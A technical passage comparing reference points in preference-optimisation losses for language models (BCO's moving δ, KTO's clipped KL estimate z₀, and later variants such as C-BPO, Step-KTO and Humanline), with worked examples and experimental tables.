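Real prompts also have unrated responses, and training can move probability between these and the rated ones. Suppose the reference policy gives the two rated responses 0.1 each and the unrated ones 0.8 in total, with the same thumbs-up rates as before. The rated responses can now reach their targets for any δ that does not push their combined probability above 1. They end at 0.30 and 0.033 with δ = 0, at 0.18 and 0.02 with δ = −0.511, and at 0.015 and 0.0017 with δ = −3, and the odds between them are nine to one in all three cases.

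A fixed δ therefore sets the total probability of the two rated responses, but no longer affects which one the policy favours or how strongly. At δ = −0.511 the total is 0.2, as under the reference policy. It rises to 0.33 at δ = 0 and falls to about 0.02 at δ = −3.

A moving δ doesn't determine this total. If the implicit rewards of all rated responses fall by the same amount, the midpoint δ falls with them and the loss doesn't change. DPO's loss is also unchanged by such a fall, even when it is confined to the responses to one prompt. BCO's loss does change in that case, because δ hardly moves.

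For the rice prompt's low policy, fixing δ at 0 makes training push B up with a weight of 0.83 and A down with a weight of only 0.09, which tends to restore the lost probability. With δ at the midpoint, both weights are 0.41, and B can keep falling if its gradient resembles A's. The moving average slows the fall slightly. When rewards are falling, δ lags above the current midpoint, which strengthens the upward push on B and weakens the downward push on A.

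### Experiments with and without the shift

To test the shift, Jung and colleagues ran the same loss with δ fixed at zero. They first ran SFT on the preferred responses with Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The training sets included UltraFeedback and Capybara, a set of conversations about a quarter as large. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the test data, over three random seeds.

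Training with δ = 0 gave better results than the SFT model in every case but worse results than DPO. BCO clearly beat the δ = 0 version and roughly matched DPO in most cases. The two larger models scored higher with BCO than with DPO on UltraFeedback, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Every method used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate. Liu and colleagues found that DPO often worked better with β well below 0.1. Since BCO with the midpoint resembles DPO with half the β, part of its performance may come from a better effective β. The δ = 0 version might also have done better with settings tuned for it.

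Jung and colleagues took two measurements to look for the mechanism. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.2 3B, the error term was smaller for BCO than for the δ = 0 loss. This is weak evidence, because the formula for δ is designed to reduce that term. They also estimated KL(π_ref‖π_θ) during training. BCO reached about the same value as DPO, while policies trained with the δ = 0 loss or KTO stayed much closer to the reference policy. KTO's reference point, which cannot go below zero, collapsed to zero during training.

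Jung and colleagues estimated KL(π_ref‖π_θ) from the average log-ratio over the dataset's responses, because the average implicit reward under the reference policy is −β KL(π_ref‖π_θ). But the average implicit reward over equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses is also the midpoint δ, so the estimate measures how far the reward level has fallen. A loss with its zero fixed at 0 counteracts that fall, while a loss with a moving zero does not, which is consistent with the larger divergence they observed with a moving zero. They read this larger divergence as a sign that the model has learned more from the preferences, but it could equally mean that both responses in a typical pair have become less likely.

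The judge's verdicts may also reflect length. These are the average lengths of the two smaller models' answers, in tokens:

| | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, Capybara | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, Capybara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 326 | 387 | 325 | 375 |
| KTO | 298 | 323 | 317 | 345 |
| BCO with δ = 0 | 283 | 324 | 310 | 331 |
| BCO | 333 | 417 | 337 | 398 |

BCO's answers were 9% to 29% longer than those of the δ = 0 version. Jung and colleagues note that length rose roughly in line with performance. They told the judge to ignore length but did not correct these win rates for it, so some of the shift's apparent benefit may come from a preference for longer answers.

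The third dataset, HelpSteer2, contains helpfulness scores for individual responses. Jung and colleagues counted the top score of 4 as a thumbs-up and everything lower as a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt and dropped ties. BCO beat DPO with all four models, while KTO beat it only with the small ones. The δ = 0 loss performed much like KTO.

BCO and DPO differ in more than their losses here, because BCO also uses information about absolute quality. The 7,221 pairs contain 14,442 responses, of which 38.65% have a thumbs-up. The scores in a pair always differ, so at most one response can have the 4 needed for a thumbs-up. In about 23% of pairs, both responses have a thumbs-down. BCO pushes both down, while DPO still favours the better one. BCO's lead over DPO may come from this extra information. The comparison with KTO has a different problem. Jung and colleagues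 state that they gave thumbs-down responses a weight of 1.58 in KTO, although these were already the majority. Unless this is a misprint for thumbs-up, the weighting made the imbalance worse.

They also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2 and tested them on standard benchmarks. The table includes IPO, a pairwise method with a squared loss, and NCA, a pointwise method that needs several responses per prompt. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

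| | Llama 3.1 8B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | Qwen2.5 7B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 8.19 | 30.3 | 20.4 | 8.48 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| NCA | 8.32 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 8.45 | 30.2 | 49.0 |
| BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

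BCO has the highest ArenaHard scores, but its leads over the next method are smaller than the margins of error, which are about two points. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen model scored slightly lower after BCO than before any of this training. The table has no row for δ = 0, so it doesn't show how much the shift contributed, and the evidence that the shift helps comes from the GPT-4o comparisons.

### One δ for all prompts

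The midpoint theorem applies to a single pair, but BCO uses one δ for the whole dataset. Some prompts are easy, so most responses to them earn a thumbs-up. Suppose the two responses to an easy prompt have thumbs-up rates of 90% and 50%, and those to a hard prompt have rates of 50% and 10%. The gap in log-odds is 2.20 for both prompts. With even reference probabilities and β = 1, the Bradley–Terry solution therefore gives the better response a probability of 0.90 on both prompts.

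An exact fit would need δ = −1.61 for the easy prompt and δ = 0.59 for the hard one. With a single δ that follows the average reward, training settles at δ = −0.60:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BCO with one moving δ | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| BCO with δ = 0 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The moving δ raises both probabilities. This helps on the easy prompt and hurts on the hard one, and no constant can correct both.

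If unrated responses can absorb probability, the policy can reach odds of nine to one on both prompts. But the loss then also pushes the policy to make each response to the easy prompt nine times as likely, relative to the reference policy, as the corresponding response to the hard one. A prompt's difficulty doesn't indicate which answer is better, so learning it may waste some of the model's capacity, as Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest for pointwise losses in general.

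If the data contains pairs, a developer could avoid the problem by setting δ to each pair's midpoint. Published code for the paired version instead sets δ to the average reward of all chosen and rejected responses in a batch (Zare Chavoshi, 2025, *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*). The gradient also passes through δ in this code, so the loss does not push the batch's average reward up or down.

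With single ratings, the prompts can differ between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down groups. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, in the TRL training library's documentation, gives the example of a model that writes well but codes badly. Most of its thumbs-up ratings come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down ratings from coding prompts, so a classifier can separate the groups by topic without judging the answers. TRL offers a correction called underlying distribution matching. A second classifier estimates from the prompts how common each kind is in one group relative to the other, and the library limits the estimated ratio to between 0.5 and 10. This evens out the mix of prompts, but δ is still the same for all of them.

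### Unbalanced ratings

BCO sets δ midway between the average reward of thumbs-up responses and that of thumbs-down responses, however many responses each group has. A plain average over all responses would instead be closer to the larger group's average. For example, if thumbs-up responses have an average reward of 0.5, thumbs-down responses have an average of −1.5, and nine responses in ten have a thumbs-down, the midpoint is −0.5 and the plain average is −1.3. With δ at the midpoint, a typical response in either group has a weight of 0.27 in the loss. With δ at the plain average, the weight is 0.14 for a thumbs-up and 0.45 for a thumbs-down, so the group with more responses also has more weight per response.

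The distinction matters because software has not always followed the formula. An older version of Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* describes δ as the moving average of all implicit rewards. Jung and colleagues avoided the problem on HelpSteer2 by sampling thumbs-up responses more often, which makes the two averages equal.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, encountered this imbalance when adapting a model to one person's writing. They treat the person's past texts as thumbs-up responses and other people's texts, which are usually far more numerous, as thumbs-down responses. They criticise BCO for averaging the two groups jointly, a criticism that fits the older library description better than it fits Jung and colleagues' formula. Their method, C-BPO, keeps a separate moving average for each group and places δ halfway between the two averages.

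C-BPO also changes the loss, because other people's texts are not bad texts. Much of what they contain, such as correct grammar or the usual form of a headline, suits the target user too. With ℓ₊ = −log σ(r̂ − δ) and ℓ₋ = −log σ(δ − r̂), the loss is

L = E_user[ℓ₊] + (1/(1 − α)) max(0, E_others[ℓ₋] − α E_user[ℓ₋]),

where α is an estimate of how much the other texts resemble the user's. The subtraction removes the part of the penalty that falls on shared features, and the maximum stops the corrected penalty from going below zero.

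Ma and colleagues tested a Mistral 7B model on five writing tasks, with equal numbers of texts from the user and from others. They scored the output by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the user wrote.

| | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
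| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

On every task, BCO did better than KTO but worse than simple imitation of the user, so treating other people's texts as bad examples did more harm than good. With balanced data, most of C-BPO's gain probably comes from the corrected penalty.

In another test, Ma and colleagues varied the ratio of other people's texts to the user's, using the 40 users with the longest histories. Without the separate moving averages, performance dropped when the ratio moved away from one. With 1.5 texts from others for each of the user's and only a short history, performance fell below SFT's. The averages mattered little once the history was long. Removing them stops both the separate tracking of the two groups and the smoothing over batches, so either could account for the benefit.

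### BCO as one term among several

The most common later use of the shift may be in models that handle images as well as text. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training such models with DPO alone on a large dataset could produce repetitive answers and poor reasoning. Its method, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), adds to DPO a BCO loss and an SFT loss on the preferred response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives the weights as 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for BCO and 1.0 for SFT. An 8B model trained this way scored 67.0% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, 8.7 points more than before the training. That gain comes from the whole recipe, including a new dataset of about three million pairs.

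Wang and colleagues include BCO so that the model learns the absolute quality of each response. A moving δ limits this, because a response counts as good if its implicit reward is above the recent average. If all rewards fall together, δ falls too, and BCO does not penalize the drop. The SFT term depends on the preferred response's actual probability, so it is better suited to preventing the collapse they saw with DPO.

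For a pair whose midpoint is near δ, the BCO term acts mainly as a second pairwise loss whose gradient shrinks more slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of zero, the gradient weight is 0.40 for the DPO term and 0.10 for the BCO term. At a gap of 4, the weights are 0.014 and 0.024.

*OCC-MLLM-CoT-Alpha* (2025), which trains a model to recognise partly hidden objects, reuses all three terms, including the shift. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the DPO and SFT terms and drops BCO.

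## KTO: the KL divergence as the reference point

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it takes its reference point from the trained model's own responses instead of the rated ones. This reference point is the KL divergence KL(π_θ‖π_ref), the average log-ratio between the trained model and the reference policy over responses the trained model would write. Unlike BCO's midpoint, which can fall below zero during training, a KL divergence is never negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who designed KTO, report that this reference point improves the model, but Jung and colleagues, who designed BCO, argue that it limits the model's performance.

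### Prospect theory's value function

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome z, such as a sum of money, by comparing it with a reference point z₀. Its value to them is

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀.

In experiments with gambles, the median person had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. An α below 1 means that each further dollar adds less than the one before, and a λ above 1 means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. For this person, receiving $100 has a value of 57.5 if they expected nothing and −129.5 if they expected $200.

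The full theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave that part out because users never see the whole distribution of a model's responses. They replace money with the log-ratio log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and they replace the power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ. Like the power function, σ flattens as outcomes move away from the reference point in either direction.

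Ethayarajh and colleagues define a broad family of losses in which each response's value depends on its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio over some chosen distribution of responses. DPO belongs to this family, and its reference point is the reward of a single response, the rejected one. For KTO, they assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written, so they average over the policy's own responses.

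### The loss

For a response y to a prompt x, let

u = β(log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z₀), with z₀ = KL(π_θ(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)).

The implicit reward r̂ is β times the log-ratio, so u = r̂ − βz₀. The trained policy's own responses have an average implicit reward of exactly βz₀. KTO therefore treats a response as a gain if its implicit reward is higher than that average. The loss is

L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)],

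where v = λ_D σ(u) and λ_y = λ_D for a desirable response, and v = λ_U σ(−u) and λ_y = λ_U for an undesirable one. Both weights are 1 by default. When one kind of rating is scarce, Ethayarajh and colleagues raise its weight, usually so that the desirable examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. In one test with Llama 7B, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set λ_D to 13.33, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO.

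KTO's loss differs from BCO's in how it handles disagreement. Suppose a share q of the ratings for one response are thumbs-up. With both weights at 1, the average loss for that response is

q σ(−u) + (1 − q) σ(u) = q + (1 − 2q) σ(u).

KTO's expected loss falls steadily as u rises if q, the probability of a thumbs-up, is above one half, and as u drops if q is below one half, so no finite u minimizes it. BCO's loss is smallest when u equals the log-odds of a thumbs-up, so BCO fits the approval rate, whereas KTO only pushes u in the direction of the majority rating.

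Suppose a developer relabels each winner for the rice prompt as a thumbs-up and each loser as a thumbs-down. B then gets a thumbs-up two thirds of the time and A one third, and KTO's loss is smallest when the policy always answers B. This is true for any fixed z₀, because making B more likely raises σ(u) for B and lowers it for A. The reference point here affects only the path training takes to the optimum. In a real model, prompts share parameters and training stops after a set number of steps, so the path can change the result.

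### Estimating z₀ from mismatched pairs

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take the m examples that a processor handles together and pair each prompt with the next example's response. The estimate is

ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) Σ log(π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i)/π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i))),

where the last prompt gets the first response. The answer about cooked rice might thus serve as a response to a question about car tyres. All m examples share the resulting ẑ₀, and the calculation costs one extra forward pass. They avoid the correctly matched responses because these are often clearly good or bad examples, whose rewards are unusually large.

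If four mismatched log-ratios are 3, −1, −4 and −2, their average is −1, and clipping sets ẑ₀ to zero. Clipping makes sense because ẑ₀ estimates a KL divergence, which is never negative. It reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it upwards. Mismatching also biases the estimate, because the responses do not come from the policy. If training makes the dataset's texts less likely after any prompt, the average is negative even though the true divergence is positive.

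Training treats ẑ₀ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this for stability, but the form of the loss suggests another reason. For an undesirable response the loss is σ(u), which falls when z₀ rises, so a gradient through z₀ would encourage the policy to move away from the reference policy just to raise z₀. For a desirable response, the gradient would encourage the policy to move closer to the reference policy just to lower z₀.

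Without this gradient, however, one of their explanations of KTO is harder to accept. They say that if the model raises the reward of a desirable example in a blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and no progress is made. A prompt with two responses shows what happens. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies KTO to a two-way classifier whose reference probability is always one half, which makes z₀ easy to compute exactly. If p is the probability of the desirable answer, its log-ratio minus z₀ is (1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)). For the rice prompt, where the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.2, the same calculation gives

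(1 − p) log(4p/(1 − p)).

This is 0 at p = 0.2, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.55 at p = 0.8, and it returns to zero as p approaches 1. The value function therefore assigns no gain to a policy that always answers B, because B is then as good as the policy's average response. But each thumbs-up for B still raises its probability, even though the rising divergence lowers B's value, because the update ignores the effect of this change on z₀.

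### The gradient peaks at the reference point

The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)σ(−u). The gradient of the loss for one desirable response is therefore

−λ_D β σ(u)σ(−u) ∇log π_θ(y|x),

and for an undesirable response the sign is positive and λ_U replaces λ_D. The table compares the weight σ(u)σ(−u) with the weight σ(−u) that a classifier loss such as BCO's gives a desirable response at the same distance from its zero.

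| u | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, either kind of response | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Classifier loss, desirable response | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

Both losses give little weight to desirable responses that score well above zero. Below zero, the same reward shift can increase a response's weight under one loss and reduce it under the other. At u = −2, a desirable response has a weight of 0.88 under the classifier loss and 0.105 under KTO. Lowering the zero by 2 would raise u to 0, which would increase KTO's weight to 0.25 but reduce the classifier's to 0.50.

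Ethayarajh and colleagues see the small weights far from zero as an advantage, because a desirable response with a very low implicit reward may be mislabelled, and KTO mostly ignores it. They acknowledge that the response may also be correctly labelled but hard for the model to learn, in which case KTO underfits, and they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. Jung and colleagues prefer the classifier loss because it lets the model keep learning from such examples. Which loss is better depends on how many of the low-scoring desirable responses are mislabelled.

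A positive z₀ also shifts the balance between the two kinds of rating. Suppose a desirable response has an implicit reward of 1 and an undesirable one has −1. With z₀ = 0, both have a weight of 0.197. With βz₀ = 1, the desirable response has a weight of 0.250 and the undesirable one 0.105. Training therefore concentrates on making desirable responses more likely, and it stops making undesirable ones less likely at an earlier point.

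The size of this effect depends on β. At KTO's usual β of 0.1, a response reaches u = −2 when its log-ratio is 20 below z₀, which is an average of 0.1 per token for a 200-token response. A KL divergence of 5 moves u by only 0.5, which changes each example's weight by at most 0.05. At this β, z₀ has a large effect on individual weights only if the divergence is in the tens.

### Equivalent rewards with different values

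Two rewards that differ only by a prompt term have the same optimal policy and predict the same comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that such rewards can still imply different values for the people who read the responses. They define the value of a response as

V(x, y) = σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀(x)))

and add a constant c to every reward while holding z₀ fixed. Because σ is strictly increasing, every value rises if c is positive and falls if it is negative.

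For the rice prompt with β = 0.5 and z₀ = 1, rewards of 1.00 for A and 1.69 for B have values of 0.50 and 0.59. At these rewards, A only matches what people expected. Adding 2 to both rewards raises the values to 0.73 and 0.79, which makes both answers clear gains. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two cases because the difference between the rewards is the same in both.

The result holds only if z₀ is fixed. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' general definition, the reference point is an average reward over responses to the same prompt. Adding a prompt term to every reward shifts this average by the same amount, so the values do not change. The theorem therefore applies to a reader whose standard comes from elsewhere, such as from using a different assistant. It does not describe a choice that arises within KTO training, where the implicit rewards for a prompt cannot all shift together.

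Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why people favoured KTO more strongly than an automatic judge did. They trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, and collected 214 human comparisons for each method. People preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time, and preferred DPO's to the dataset's own 62.1% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. The theorem shows that a good fit to comparisons can leave people's values undetermined, but it gives no reason to expect KTO to match those values better.

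### What removing z₀ costs

To test the reference point, Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated their UltraFeedback experiment on the Mistral model with z₀ fixed at 0. They also tried two other value functions while keeping KTO's z₀. One is log σ, which gives BCO's classifier loss with KTO's reference point. The other is linear, so every example has the same weight.

| | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six tests |
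|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| Classifier loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

Fixing z₀ at 0 lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points and the BBH score by 3.6. These drops are not large compared with the noise. Every GSM8K score for this model is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be on a test of 200 questions. If the test was that small, the difference is eight questions and its standard error is about five points. On BBH, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score by 7.2 points, twice as much as fixing z₀ at 0 did. Still, the version with z₀ fixed at 0 scored lower on all six benchmarks, which makes a small real benefit from z₀ plausible.

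The shape of the loss mattered more than its reference point in this experiment. Switching to the classifier loss lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, but raised the TydiQA score by 5.4. This is hard to reconcile with Jung and colleagues' preference for that loss, but the experiment did not include their midpoint.

### The collapse of z₀

Jung and colleagues object to KTO's clipping, which stops the reference point from going below 0. KTO raises the implicit rewards of desirable responses above the reference point and lowers those of undesirable ones below it, so the average implicit reward over the data tends to stay near the reference point. But the average implicit reward under the reference policy must fall for the trained policy to move away from that policy, and a clipped reference point cannot fall below 0 with it. They conclude that clipping keeps the trained policy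 too close to where it started.

Their plots are consistent with this account. KTO stayed closer to the reference policy than BCO did, and in a run with Llama 3.1 8B on Capybara, ẑ₀ dropped to zero early in training.

An example shows how the zero could have this effect. Suppose both kinds of response have lost probability, so that a desirable response has an implicit reward of −0.5 and an undesirable one has −1.5. KTO's loss then has these weights for different positions of the zero:

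| Implicit reward treated as zero | Upward weight on the desirable response | Downward weight on the undesirable response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.149 |
| −1 (the midpoint) | 0.235 | 0.235 |

With the reference point at 0, the upward push is stronger than the downward push and works against a further fall of both responses, while at the midpoint the two pushes are equal. A developer may or may not want this resistance, which keeps the policy closer to the reference but also protects the probability of good responses. The resistance is weaker than in a classifier loss. For the rice prompt's low policy, KTO with z₀ = 0 pushes B up with a weight of 0.14 and A down with 0.08, compared with 0.83 and 0.09 for the classifier loss with δ = 0.

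Ethayarajh and colleagues predict this collapse, saying that the estimate will quickly approach zero if developers first do SFT on the same responses that KTO then treats as desirable. They argue that the model has already learned what is desirable and mainly spreads the probability of undesirable responses over others. They advise setting ẑ₀ to 0 in this case to save computation. Jung and colleagues had done SFT on the preferred responses before their main comparisons, so their models met this condition. The model in the z₀ ablation, however, had learned from a different dataset, UltraChat, before KTO training on UltraFeedback. The reference point can therefore be useful in one study and have no effect in the other without the results contradicting each other.

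But the collapsed estimate is still wrong, because the exact KL divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical, and Jung and colleagues' own plot shows that the KTO policy had moved. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that ẑ₀ may be too low, because the policy can learn to avoid undesirable texts whatever the prompt. A more accurate estimate would put the reference point above 0. Jung and colleagues want it below 0, so improving KTO's estimator would move the reference point further from where they want it.

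The learning rate is another possible reason for the small movement. Jung and colleagues trained all their methods on these datasets at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, and they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. A rate ten times lower could by itself keep a policy near its start. But the learning rate does not fully explain why the two studies disagree, since Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate in most of their experiments and still found KTO as good as DPO or better.

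The best evidence for Jung and colleagues' view is that BCO outperformed the same loss with δ = 0 at the same learning rate, which shows that the reference point matters for a classifier loss. The result may not carry over to KTO, whose loss has small weights where the classifier loss has its largest. Settling the matter would require training with KTO's loss, changing only the reference point, and repeating the comparison at several learning rates.

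Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) come close to this test in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. They trained LLaDA 8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several passes instead of going from left to right. The exact probability of a response is intractable to compute for such a model, so they estimated a lower bound on its logarithm from random maskings. Estimating the KL divergence as well would have taken too much computation, so they kept KTO's loss but used the average reward of the rated responses in each batch as the reference point, without clipping it. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, with ties split equally.

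| β | Learning rate | Zero fixed at 0 | Zero at the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The moving zero gained 5.3 to 9.3 points, well beyond the sampling error of about two points. With β at 0.2, raising the learning rate fivefold did not help the fixed-zero version. Both findings support Jung and colleagues, because they show that allowing the zero to become negative can improve KTO's own loss. But the experiment did not include the usual estimate of z₀, and the noise in a diffusion model's rewards may make a batch average especially useful.

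Jindal and colleagues describe subtracting the batch average as a standard way to reduce variance. In KTO, unlike in a basic policy-gradient method, this also changes the average gradient, because it changes every example's weight σ(u)σ(−u). Jindal and colleagues prove that no baseline shared by the whole batch gives less estimation noise in the centred rewards than the batch average. But adding any fixed number to that average gives equally little noise, so the proof does not justify setting the zero at the average itself.

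### Other ways of computing z₀

Later work often keeps KTO's value function but averages over different responses to get the reference point. Even papers that present the method as ordinary KTO define z₀ differently. *ToolRec* (2026), on recommending queries to phone assistant users, describes it as the expected KL divergence across the whole dataset. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as the average per-token log-ratio of the preferred responses in a batch. Under that definition, a typical preferred response has a log-ratio equal to z₀ and gets the largest weight, while most rejected responses fall below z₀ and get less.

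A fixed answer can also supply the reference point. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), which studies how to make a model forget particular texts, includes a version of KTO that computes the KL term on the response "I don't know". The loss lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten relative to this term. As "I don't know" becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy, the reference point rises and the loss lowers the probability of the unwanted text less strongly.

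*Safe at the Margins* (2025), which studies safety training for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, attributes unstable rewards and gradients in KTO to the way z₀ flattens the loss. With β = 1, a response with a log-ratio of 2 has a weight of 0.105 if the KL divergence is 0, and 0.250 if the divergence is 2. The paper considers the first response more desirable because it achieves the same reward with less divergence, and objects to its smaller weight. Its variant, KTO-S, adds a sign correction to the KL term. However, KTO is designed to give a small weight to a desirable response whose reward is already well above the reference point, which is zero here.

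Other researchers divide the response into parts and give each part its own reference point. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics. A larger model marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, and the loss compares the log-ratio of that step with a KL divergence computed for steps. This lets a good step in a failed solution count as a gain, whereas with one reference point for the whole solution it can only lose probability. *Step-KTO* adds this loss to the ordinary KTO loss for the final answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 53.4% to 63.2%.

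Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, do the same for the functions in a computer program. They rewrite each solution as several functions, generate tests for them, and label each function by whether it passes. If a program fails because of its last function, the added loss raises the probability of the earlier functions and lowers only that of the last. Before training, a 1.5B model solved 5.4% of the problems in the programming benchmark BigCodeBench Hard. Training with this method gave a score 11.5% higher in relative terms than ordinary KTO, a difference of less than one percentage point. Neither study separates the effect of the local reference points from that of the more detailed labels.

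The reference point can also come from a chosen set of examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use KTO to train a system that picks a car's path from 256 candidates. They keep the quarter of the candidates closest to what a human driver did and sort them by a safety score into desirable, undesirable and intermediate paths. The intermediate paths are safe but not very good, and z₀ is their average log-ratio. They argue that an average over all candidates would mostly reflect unsafe or impossible paths. That is true if every candidate is weighted equally, but KTO's original definition weights each response by its probability, so paths that the policy almost never chooses would matter little. Fine-tuning with KTO and a second loss on the safety scores raised the driving score from 88.3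 to 89.6, but they did not compare this z₀ with another.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, keep the formula for z₀ but replace the reference policy with a copy of the model every k steps (a hard update). If the copy is of the current model, z₀ and the implicit rewards return to zero, and every example again has KTO's maximum weight of 0.25, including those that had drifted too far to have much effect. The method also limits how much individual tokens can contribute to the update. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, training on newly sampled responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary training on a fixed dataset. The modified method closed this gap using the fixed dataset.

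## Fitting rewards one response at a time

Many datasets contain numerical scores. A reward model can score any response, GPT-4 can grade answers from 0 to 10, and a test suite can report what share of its tests a program passes. Converting such scores into pairs or thumbs throws away much of what they show about quality. Some methods keep the scores and fit the implicit reward to them directly, using the identity

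r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The right side is the implicit reward of the optimal policy, so a policy π_θ can learn it by regression:

L = ½ E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − r̂_θ(x, y))²],

where V(x) stands for β log Z(x). Because the loss takes one response at a time, V(x) does not cancel as it does in DPO, and its value has to come from somewhere. Adding h(x) to every reward for a prompt also adds h(x) to β log Z(x). If V(x) moves with the rewards, the shift has no effect. If V(x) stays where it was, the shift acts exactly like an error in V(x).

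### What a wrong value does

For the rice prompt, with rewards of 1.00 for A and 1.69 for B, β log Z(x) is 1.235 and the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.50. Suppose the training responses come from the reference policy, so A appears four times as often as B. The table shows the policy that minimises the loss for several values of V(x).

| V(x) | Target for A | Target for B | Fitted probability of B |
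|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (term left out) | 1.00 | 1.69 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 1.14 (average reward under π_ref) | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1.235 (correct) | −0.235 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 2.00 | −1.00 | −0.31 | 0.88 |

When V(x) is too low, the target probabilities add up to more than one. The policy cannot match both, and it favours A because errors on A count four times as much. When V(x) is too high, the targets are too low for both responses, and the policy lowers the probability of A for the same reason. If A and B appeared equally often in the data, every value in the table up to 1.50 would give the correct answer of 0.50.

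Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, prove a general bound on the error. Let μ be the distribution of the training responses, π_V the policy that minimises the loss for a fixed V, and V_π(x) the value that would fit π_V best. Then

|log(π_V(y|x)/π\*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) max_y |(V_π(x) − V(x))(1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|.

The error disappears if V(x) equals V_π(x), or if the data already follow the fitted policy, as in the case with equal numbers of A and B. A smaller β loosens the bound.

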